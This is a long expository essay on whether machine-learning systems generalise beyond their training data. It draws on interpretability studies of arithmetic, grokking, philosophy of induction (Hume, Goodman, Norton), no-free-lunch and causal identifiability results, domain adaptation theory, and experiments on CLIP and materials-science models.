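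The researchers used activation patching. They recorded the model's internal activity on one arithmetic problem, then ran the model on a second problem while replacing a single component's activity with the recording. If the answer shifted towards that of the first problem, the component mattered. In the middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's success on each of the four operations.

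Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to recognisable rules of thumb, or *heuristics*. One unit is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule is enough to find the answer, but together they can be. Suppose one rule raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three.

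To check that the model relies on these units, they switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums to which that type's rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant units in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They found no sign that the model had started with a different method or was switching to one. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising answers and following an algorithm.

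This is good evidence about how these models get their answers but weaker evidence about unseen cases, because Nikankin and colleagues did not withhold any part of arithmetic from training. Each rule also covers thousands of sums, so the mechanism applies well beyond individual examples. Other researchers had found that models with extra training in addition represent numbers with periodic waves, and Nikankin and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation. They also note that their categories are easy for people to recognise, and that all four models treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. A model that received the digits separately might learn something closer to the method taught in school. Their prompts require an immediate answer, so the results do not apply to a model that writes out its working.

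### A network that found an exact rule

The best counterexample to the sceptical view comes from much smaller networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers incomplete tables of mathematical operations and tested them on the missing entries. Many of the operations used *modular arithmetic*, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With 113 hours on the clock, 100 + 50 is 37. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication of its size or order.

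Power and colleagues trained a network on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97. The network got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps but did little better than chance on the other half until about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps, it was almost perfect on that half too. The researchers named this delayed success *grokking*.

The delay isn't essential, although it attracted a lot of attention. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that it disappears when the network trains on a larger share of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced a delay on image and language tasks and removed it from arithmetic. The calculation that networks perform by the end of training matters more to the question of what they learn.

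Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out that calculation for addition with 113 numbers. The network had trained on 30% of the possible pairs, and they tested it on all the rest. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is a whole number of full turns divided by 113, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Then it adds the angles of the two numbers by using identities from school trigonometry, such as

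cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Adding angles handles the wrap-around because a full turn returns to the starting point. The network scores each candidate answer c using cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single value of w, the closest wrong answer could score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several values of w, which makes the correct answer's total clearly higher than the others.

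The method is correct for every pair, and nobody had given the network the trigonometry. This refutes the claim that training can only produce collections of approximate rules. Nanda and colleagues also found that the method developed gradually while the test score was still poor, and that training later removed the parts of the network that had stored individual answers.

Inductive bias seems to explain why. Power and colleagues found that *weight decay*, which pushes parameters towards zero during training, more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the alternatives they tried. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one explanation is that a memorising mechanism and a general one compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The bias doesn't always help. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, Power and colleagues' networks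 only memorised their training examples, even when those made up 95% of the table.

Sceptics can reply that the network had already seen every number, and that the experimenters held out only some of the pairs. Power and colleagues also chose the training pairs at random from the whole table, so any held-out pair could have been chosen for training. By the usual definition, the held-out pairs therefore belong to the training distribution, and the experiment was an ordinary test within that distribution. The network would have learned no angle for a number that had never appeared as an input.

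Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to add numbers from 0 to 99. When they held out pairs at random, the model answered all of them correctly. They then held out the 441 pairs in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60, and trained it again on the remaining 95% of pairs. Accuracy dropped sharply inside this block, even though every number still appeared in many other sums and anyone who had learned to add could have filled the gap. The same happened with modular addition and with blocks of other sizes and positions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on similar cases, much as Kang and colleagues found that their video models do.

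GPT-2 may never have found the trigonometric method, so Hu and colleagues also repeated a grokking experiment with some of the pairs removed. The network's test accuracy again rose after it had memorised the training set, but remained far below its training accuracy. This result is the strongest evidence against the counterexample. Training can produce an exact rule, but whether it does seems to depend on which cases are missing, even when the remaining cases are enough to work out the rule.

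The reply is weaker against a harder version of the task. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024), a transformer learned to add 16 numbers on a clock with 257 hours. It saw about 100 million examples out of more than 10³⁸ possible inputs, so looking up similar cases could hardly have worked. On held-out cases, 99.8% of its answers were off by at most one, compared with 1.3% when it was trained with a standard choice of examples and loss function. The researchers did not give the network the rule, but they had to design the training around the task.

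Hu and colleagues got larger language models to extrapolate by putting the rule for column addition in the input, step by step, and training the models to recite and follow it. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the models could add numbers of up to twelve digits with over 95% accuracy.

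## The view that data alone cannot settle what lies beyond them

When networks learned to tell stars from moons, several rules fitted the training images equally well, and the architecture affected which one a network learned. In the epidemic forecasts, the fitting procedure's starting value had a similar influence. Some researchers and philosophers think that every learner is in this position, for reasons of logic. Their argument has four steps:

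1. Many different accounts of a domain agree on every case in the training cut.
2. Some of these accounts disagree about cases outside it.
3. Training samples come only from the cut, so they fit all these accounts equally well.
4. A learner that makes a definite prediction outside the cut therefore favours one account for a reason that its samples do not supply.

Anyone can take an account that fits the data and produce a rival that fits equally well by changing it only outside the region the data come from. More samples from that region can fix a shortage of data, but they cannot rule out such rivals. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. The taste of green, mushy papayas that growers never bring to market is not identifiable from market fruit, however much of it a learner tastes.

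The conclusion is modest. A prediction outside the cut may well be right, but the samples can't be the whole reason why.

Reizinger and colleagues showed this with a small transformer trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: each has as many a's as b's, and no a ever follows a b. They then gave the network openings such as abaa, which break the second rule and so never occur in training. Any continuation is compatible with the training data. The trained network completed these openings with equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, while an untrained network never did.

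Reizinger and colleagues also trained two other versions, adding examples that encouraged the equal-numbers rule in one and discouraged it in the other. All three versions reached the same minimal test error but followed the rule at very different rates. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, since neither the training error nor the test error favours it.

### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

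The philosopher David Hume made this argument in 1748. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he asked why anyone expects the next loaf of bread to be nourishing. He argued that past experience gives us information about "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time". To reach a conclusion about another loaf, we need a further premise, roughly that things which look alike will behave alike.

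Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can prove that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic can't prove it because we can imagine without contradiction something that looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Saying that the premise has worked so far and will therefore keep working is circular, because every argument from experience already assumes it. Hume wrote about other objects as well as future times, so his argument applies directly to the part of a domain left out of training.

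Hume pointed out that infants and animals also learn from experience, and that a child who has touched a candle flame avoids candles without following any argument. He attributed expectations formed from experience to custom, or habit, and did not recommend that people abandon them. Machine-learning researchers would call this habit an inductive bias.

Two centuries later, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that Hume's missing premise would not be enough. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If emeralds go on being green, those we first examine after that date will be green, but if they go on being grue, those emeralds will be blue. Both predictions assume that the future will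 resemble the past, but in different respects.

Goodman answered the obvious objection, that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not, by adding the word "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen otherwise, and would find "green" contrived. The definitions are symmetrical, so their form gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

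In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2004) accepts that patterns can continue in many ways, but notes that this was already well known. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons had warned that an apparent law might hold without exception up to some point and then fail. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

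Norton thinks that only the symmetry was new in Goodman's puzzle, and that in ordinary circumstances other facts break that symmetry. For example, an emerald's colour comes from traces of metals such as chromium, and the chemistry does not depend on when someone first looks at the stone. This is a good reason to expect unexamined emeralds to be green, but a list of the colours of examined emeralds does not contain this chemical fact.

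### Counting the possibilities

*No free lunch* theorems are a quantitative version of the argument. Suppose a lamp has three switches, and an observer has seen whether it lights at five of the eight possible switch settings. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off.

| Switches | Lamp | Rule A: second and third switches both on | Rule B: at least two switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
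| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | unseen | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | unseen | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | unseen | 1 | 1 |

Both rules fit the five observations. So do six others, because the lamp may be on or off in each of the three unseen settings, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the table. In each unseen setting, the lamp is on in four completions and off in four, so any prediction for that setting is right in exactly half of them.

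A learner that adopts rule A gets all three unseen settings right if rule A is true but only one if rule B is true, and the reverse holds for a learner that adopts rule B. Over the eight completions, both average 1.5 correct predictions out of three, as does a learner that always predicts darkness. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all possible yes-or-no problems.

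This average gives every completion equal weight, which is a strong assumption about the world because it means that what happens in one setting is no evidence about any other. If real domains were like this, trained systems would also score about 50% on held-out tests, and many score far higher. Goldblum and colleagues are right that the theorem does not show machine learning to be hopeless. But held-out tests can refute the equal weighting only for the kinds of cases they include, so they do not show how to weight the completions outside the cut.

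### Two causes, one set of figures

The problem is more specific when the unseen cases result from an intervention, as in the hypothetical ward where an infection might cause an inflammation, or the reverse. An example with two coins lets us work out exactly how much the data leave undetermined.

Suppose coins X and Y each land heads half the time and agree on 80% of tosses. They then both land heads on 40% of tosses, both land tails on 40%, and disagree in each of the two possible ways on 10%. An observer who watches enough tosses can estimate these four frequencies as precisely as they like, but the frequencies alone don't determine how often Y would show heads if someone set X to heads by hand.

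The answer depends on which coin influences the other. If X influences Y, the observed figures come from multiplying P(X) by P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X. Setting X removes the first factor and leaves the second, so Y shows heads with probability 0.8. If Y influences X, the figures come from multiplying P(Y) by P(X | Y). Setting X removes the second factor, so Y still shows heads with probability 0.5.

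If a hidden third factor may also influence both coins, many other answers are possible, although the observations still rule some out. X and Y both showed heads on 40% of tosses, and X showed heads while Y showed tails on another 10%. Setting X to heads would change nothing on these tosses, because X already showed heads. On the remaining 50%, X showed tails, and we cannot tell from the data what Y would have shown if X had been set to heads. The probability that Y shows heads when X is set to heads can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

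The coin example is one case of a general problem. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels of question: what tends to accompany what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Its *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that, for almost all causal models, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. A learner that has mastered every regularity in passive observations will therefore still lack the answers to some questions about interventions, unless it also has some causal information.

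### Unlabelled examples from the new domain

Engineers often know something about the conditions in which people will use a system. For example, a hospital may provide X-rays from its own machines, but without diagnoses. Learning from labelled examples in one domain and unlabelled examples in another is called *domain adaptation*. The argument seems not to apply here, because the learner receives data from outside the first domain.

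Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound on how badly it can go. For any rule h that the learner could adopt,

error of h in the new domain ≤ error of h in the training domain + D + λ.

D measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains. Any two rules available to the learner disagree with each other at some rate in each domain, and D is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors in both domains for the single rule that does best in the two together.

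The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than in the training domain, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new domain is therefore at most its training-domain error, plus D, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors in the two domains.

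An engineer can estimate the first term from the labelled examples and D from unlabelled ones, because finding where two rules disagree does not require labels. But λ includes the error of h* in the new domain, and estimating that error requires labels the engineer does not have.

An artificial example shows how much this matters. A market sells equal numbers of papayas at each even weight from 500 to 998 grams, and all of them are tasty. A new shipment contains papayas with the odd weights from 501 to 999 grams. The learner can use any rule that calls a papaya tasty if it weighs more than some cut-off. It chooses a cut-off below 500 grams, so its training error is zero. D is at most 0.004, because any range of weights contains almost the same share of each group.

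If the odd-weight papayas are tasty too, λ is 0 and the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.4%. If they are all tasteless, λ is 1 and the learner is wrong about every one. The learner has the same data in both cases, the even-weight papayas with their tastes and the odd-weight papayas without theirs, so it cannot estimate λ, even roughly.

The second possibility is absurd only because we know that a gram more or less doesn't change how a papaya tastes, which is a very weak relation but still one we supplied.

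Many methods of domain adaptation assume covariate shift, which holds in both versions of this example because a single fixed relation links weight to taste throughout. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves more generally that, even under covariate shift, the learner has no guarantee of success unless the inputs in the two domains are similar and some available rule does well in both. The paper also shows that the common practice of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs can greatly improve results on one task and make them much worse on another that looks identical to the learner.

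### What a supplied relation buys

Researchers can also work out what becomes predictable once the learner has a particular relation between the observed and unseen domains. In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim do this for causal effects measured in one population and needed in another, a problem they call *transportability*. The investigator draws a causal diagram, marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the two populations, and assumes that all other mechanisms are the same in both.

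Suppose that a trial in one city finds that a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 in young people and by 0.6 in old people. The city's population is 75% young and 25% old, so the average effect is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Another city is 25% young and 75% old, and nobody has tried the treatment there. If the cities differ only in their age mix, the effect within each age group is the same in both, and the average effect in the second city is

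0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5.

The investigator needs only a census from the second city, with no data on treatment or recovery. In general notation,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where the sum runs over the age groups z, do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, and the asterisk marks the new population.

The formula is correct only if the diagram is. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with a different variable, how well people speak a language. Suppose the first trial had grouped people by fluency instead of age and found the same figures, 0.2 for the 75% who are fluent and 0.6 for the rest. In the second city, only 25% are fluent. Fluency is correlated with age but does not affect recovery. If the second city has the same age mix but teaches the language differently, the average effect there is still 0.3, and reweighting by fluency would wrongly give 0.5. Because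 the tables of numbers are the same as before, only the diagram shows whether to reweight them.

Bareinboim and Pearl also developed a procedure that takes a diagram and either finds a correct formula or shows that the diagram and data do not determine the answer. It therefore shows exactly what a given set of causal assumptions lets us conclude from the data. However, Richens and Everitt point out that the theory applies only when all the assumptions are constraints on causal structure. Neural networks have many other inductive biases, and in many practical settings these may be enough for good decisions without any causal knowledge.

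### Whether a preference for simplicity is enough

One ambitious attempt to avoid domain-specific assumptions is to prefer simple explanations in every domain. Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise way to do this in 1964. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a rule is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that implements it. Solomonoff's method gives each rule that fits the data a weight of about 2 to the power −K, so a rule that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. The method requires no assumptions specific to papayas, coins or any other subject. It cannot be carried out exactly, because no program can calculate K for every rule.

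Goldblum and colleagues argue that ordinary neural networks have a similar preference, and that it suits the real world. As part of their evidence, they used trained networks as compressors and greatly shortened the labels of many real datasets, including tables and photographs. If labels were random, as in Wolpert's average, the chance of compressing them by 20 bits or more would be less than one in 500,000. Real labels are therefore far from typical of the possibilities that Wolpert's theorem weights equally.

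They also trained convolutional networks on a kind of data these networks were not designed for. They turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images in which each pixel stood for one column. The networks still predicted the labels well, even though patterns among neighbouring pixels were meaningless. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to their actual test error.

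Language models also favour simple sequences. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained copies of the earlier GPT-2, with random parameters, favoured repetitive sequences over irregular ones. The preference must therefore come partly from the architecture and how its parameters are initially set.

This convincingly answers anyone who uses the no free lunch theorems to claim that every problem needs its own specially designed learner, but it does not refute the four-step argument. Goldblum and colleagues say that untrained networks can guess how a sequence continues if the true sequences also tend to be simple. That condition is a claim about the world, and the samples in any one training set do not establish it for cases outside the cut. A preference for simplicity is therefore a supplied relation, although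 an unusually general one.

The evidence that real data are simple also comes from cases that researchers have collected and labelled, so it does not show that the simplest rule for the observed part of a domain holds in the rest. For the pendulum, the simplest rule that fitted the stopwatch timings of small swings was a constant period, which was badly wrong for large swings. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish between problems on which a learner generalises poorly and failures on out-of-distribution cases.

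Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, "all emeralds are grue" is shorter than "all emeralds are green". The usual reply is that adding a translator of fixed length lets a program written in one general-purpose language run in another, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. This works when the data eventually contradict the wrong rule. But if two rules agree everywhere the training data can come from, no training sample can distinguish them, and the preference between them will always depend on the choice of language.

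If a computable process generates a sequence, the total expected error of Solomonoff's method in predicting it is finite, however long the sequence becomes. But this guarantee assumes that the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction. A system trained on one part of a domain and then used on another, without further feedback, cannot correct itself this way.

### Facts about bismuth and wax

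Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general principle could settle what lies beyond the data. He compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. They have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemistry books rely on a few measurements, while the second is poor.

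The two cases differ because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton, whose slogan is that all induction is local, says that such facts license inferences even when the person making the inference is unaware of them. Even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulphur has several forms with different melting points.

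Norton thinks attempts to replace these facts with a universal principle face a dilemma. The principle that nature is uniform is false if it means that nature is uniform in every respect. If it means that nature is uniform in some respects, it is useless until someone says which, and saying which requires facts about the particular subject. Bertrand Russell tried to be specific, and one of his postulates rules out action at a distance. Norton observes that if Russell's account covered all induction, nobody could learn from experience in a universe where distant objects affected each other directly.

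*What Powers Inductive Inference?* makes the same point with the series 1, 3, 5, 7, which nobody can extend without background facts. If the numbers are the odd numbers in order, the next is 9. If they are 1 followed by the odd primes, the next is 11. If they are the house numbers on one side of a street, the series might stop at 7.

Norton also claims that his theory escapes Hume's problem, because it leaves no universal rule of induction to justify. Critics can object that the licensing facts need support too. Chemists learned by examining samples that elements are uniform, and this inference depended on other facts also learned from experience. Philosophers have long disputed whether this regress is harmful. The answer makes little difference to a learning system that has only a set of samples, because the facts that would license its predictions lie outside that set, wherever they came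 from.

Goldblum and colleagues and Norton disagree more about how much a general preference can achieve than about whether learners need one. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that one kind of learner, with one kind of bias, can do well on held-out cases from very different domains. Norton's examples are more relevant to cases outside the domain that was sampled. A learner with a dozen samples of wax from the same candle factory would do well on held-out samples from that factory, but a preference for simple rules would lead it to expect every other wax to melt at the same temperature.

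### How little might be enough

The missing relation can be general, without specifying what happens in any unseen setting of the lamp's switches. Suppose the observer learns only that turning a switch on never turns the lamp off. The lamp lights for 011, so it must also light for 111, which leaves four of the eight completions. Suppose the observer also learns that the switches are interchangeable, so that only the number switched on matters. The lamp must then light for 101 and 110 too, which leaves only rule B. Both hints would apply to many other devices, but together with the five observations they determine what this lamp does in every setting.

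The relation can also be built into a network's architecture. A network designed to add up the three switch positions before doing anything else could not distinguish 011 from 101, so its architecture would contain the information that the switches are interchangeable. A useful architecture can be described very briefly. Goldblum and colleagues cite an image-recognition network that performed nearly as well as the best of its time and whose code fits into 280 characters. They also calculate that engineers could use 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models and still measure the chosen model's error to within a few percentage points. So data can help to select a bias, but this selection favours whatever works on the distribution that supplied the examples.

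The missing relation can also come from how people collected the data. In the coin example, X and Y agree 80% of the time, which does not show whether X influences Y. Suppose an experimenter had set X by a separate random draw each time and then recorded Y. The table of results could contain the same four figures, but Y cannot have influenced X, and nothing else can have influenced both. The probability that Y shows heads when someone sets X to heads is therefore 0.8. A learner that receives only the table still can't tell whether this probability is 0.8 or 0.5, because the table does not record that the experimenter set X at random.

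Under this argument, the relation can also come from data about something else, rather than from a human designer. Timings of small swings do not contain the sine rule for a pendulum, but physics textbooks do, and a language model's training text may include those textbooks. Whether such a model has gone beyond its data depends on whether "its data" means the timings or all of its training text.

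## The view that broad training data explain success on new data

Some researchers think that most apparent generalisation comes from broad training data, as when a language model answers a pendulum problem correctly because its training data included physics textbooks. Developers now train systems on hundreds of millions of items from the web, so a test case that looks new to the experimenter often resembles something in the training set. Success on such a case shows *coverage*, meaning that the training data included similar cases, and is weak evidence that the system has learned how the domain works.

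Researchers can test whether similar cases in the training data explain a system's success by removing those cases, retraining the system and measuring how much of the success remains. The first large studies of distribution shift did not need this step because researchers knew what the systems had trained on.

### Tests from a time of known training data

In the 2010s, most research on image recognition used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid crowd workers to check the labels using the original instructions, and selected 10,000 pictures.

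Networks usually lost between 11 and 14 percentage points on the new pictures. One of the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The scores closely followed a simple rule:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

The drop in scores doesn't seem to come from developers having tuned their networks against the old test set for years. If it did, the latest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidates, scores returned almost exactly to their old level. Coverage is therefore a matter of degree. The new pictures came from the same source as the training set, but a difference in selection that the experimenters had tried hard to avoid still lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of research had raised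 it.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with larger shifts of the kind that occur in practice. In one, a network identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras that supplied no training pictures. In another, it looks for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that is not in the training data. In a third, it classifies land use in satellite images taken in later years than the training images. On that task, a standard network was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Accuracy dropped substantially on all ten datasets, and existing remedies, including methods that use several labelled environments, did not close the gap.

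Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy dropped, so these drops do not show how often a shift reduces accuracy. They also list shifts they left out because accuracy hardly changed, such as object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and rating reviews by new users.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on ordinary held-out cases against their accuracy after a shift, using axes that stretch out the scores near 0% and 100%. For many of the shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and for 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. Longer training, more data from the same distribution or a different architecture generally changed both accuracies together, so the model stayed on the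 line.

Even nearest-neighbour methods, which label a picture by finding the most similar training pictures and copying their labels, followed the same linear relationship between accuracy on the two tests. These methods use only stored examples and a measure of similarity, so accuracy that rises together on both tests does not show that a model has learned the domain's structure.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data also fails for some shifts. Among models that were right on 95% of tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The relationship also failed when random noise was added to small photographs. These results fit D'Amour and colleagues' finding that accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted accuracy on pixelated ones.

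### A network above the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses the line as a baseline. It defines a model's *effective robustness* as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ its accuracy after the shift, and β(acc₁) the accuracy after the shift that the line predicts. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. Few of the 204 models in the paper's comparison did usefully better than that.

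OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, did much better. It learned to match each picture with its caption. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match, so it can sort pictures into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. According to *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), no earlier method had shown large and consistent effective robustness.

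The size of CLIP's advantage depends on the test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists a version of CLIP that gets 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' rule predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness on that test is about 5.8 points. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same categories, this version gets 42.3%. A network trained on ImageNet would get roughly 14%, even if its ImageNet accuracy were 68%.

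On the broad-data view, CLIP may be above the line because its training data were different, not because it generalises better. ImageNet contains very few drawings and the web contains a great many, so the line describes networks for which drawings were nearly new. A competing explanation is that CLIP learned from captions what a dog is, while the other networks learned only what ImageNet's photographs of dogs look like.

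*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) supports part of this view. It attributes CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training images, and finds that the number of images, the captions and the training objective contribute little. But it does not establish which feature of that distribution matters. A training set could help because it contains drawings, or because its photographs are so varied that a network has to learn what dogs, for example, have in common.

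### Removing lookalikes, then removing a style

To separate these possibilities, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures on which others had already trained versions of CLIP. They first found that CLIP did better on test drawings that resembled pictures in the collection. It correctly identified 69% of the drawings that had a duplicate there and 35% of those with no close counterpart. This correlation alone proves little, because drawings with many lookalikes may also be more typical and so easier to recognise.

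For each test drawing, they therefore found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION training picture that was more similar to the drawing. This left LAION no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet was. The deletion removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, and CLIP's accuracy on drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet network with the same ordinary accuracy would get about 14%, so CLIP's lead shrank from roughly 36 points to 31.

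About 85% of the advantage thus remained without the lookalikes. But the researchers deleted individual pictures based on their similarity to particular test drawings. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, they removed the most similar dog sketches from the training set but kept sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP combined what it had learned about dogs from photographs with what it had learned about sketching from drawings of other subjects.

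In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed an entire style of picture from the training data. They sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand into photographs, ambiguous cases and *renditions*, which are mostly sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection. At least 6.4% of the pictures left after the earlier deletion were renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million pictures that the classifier labelled as photographs with high confidence, and compared it with versions trained on equally large sets that included renditions. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed pictures in the wrong style.

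| Training set of 57 million pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on photographs. The ratio of the photograph-only version's accuracy to the random-sample version's was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger training sets. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent out-of-distribution success came from training on images in the supposedly unseen style.

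Some transfer remained. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and networks trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But part of the 17.8% may come from sorting mistakes. The researchers set the classifier so that 98% of the pictures it accepted as photographs in a validation sample really were photographs. At that rate, more than a million of the 57 million pictures would be misfiled.

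Together, the two experiments rule out the simplest version of the broad-data view, that a network succeeds because it has seen nearly the same picture before. They are consistent with a subtler version, in which the training data must cover the style and the subject but not every pairing of the two. Success on a missing pairing would be combinatorial generalisation, a real achievement but a smaller one than recognising a dog in a style never seen before. Neither experiment establishes that this happened, because nobody counted how many pairings were missing from the training data.

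Other comparisons point to the data, with some complications. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attribute CLIP's robustness to natural shifts at least partly to overlap with its training data, and find CLIP less robust than ImageNet-trained models to computer-made distortions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training collections. Their failure rates on one set of renditions were between 6.3% and 9.5%, but differed much more when the pictures' hue or brightness changed. All four were trained on large web collections that presumably included many renditions, which would explain their similar failure rates on that set.

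Training data do not fully explain success on new data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that carefully selected training data make CLIP models rely less on a picture's background. But it also compares two networks trained on the same data, one of which divides pictures more finely. When the size of the object changed, that network scored 30.5% on a measure of errors due to the background, and the other scored 50.7%.

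### New elements in familiar surroundings

It is easy to see that a sketch differs from a photograph, but in other fields it is harder to judge by inspection whether a test case is new. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on databases of up to a million materials. In each test they withheld one group, such as every material containing magnesium, and trained models on the rest. Most of their analysis concerns formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a material forms from its elements.

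When a single element was withheld from training, a graph neural network called ALIGNN achieved an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a much simpler method that adds up many small decision trees did so in 68%. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The models seemed to have extrapolated to chemistry they had never seen, although they failed badly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

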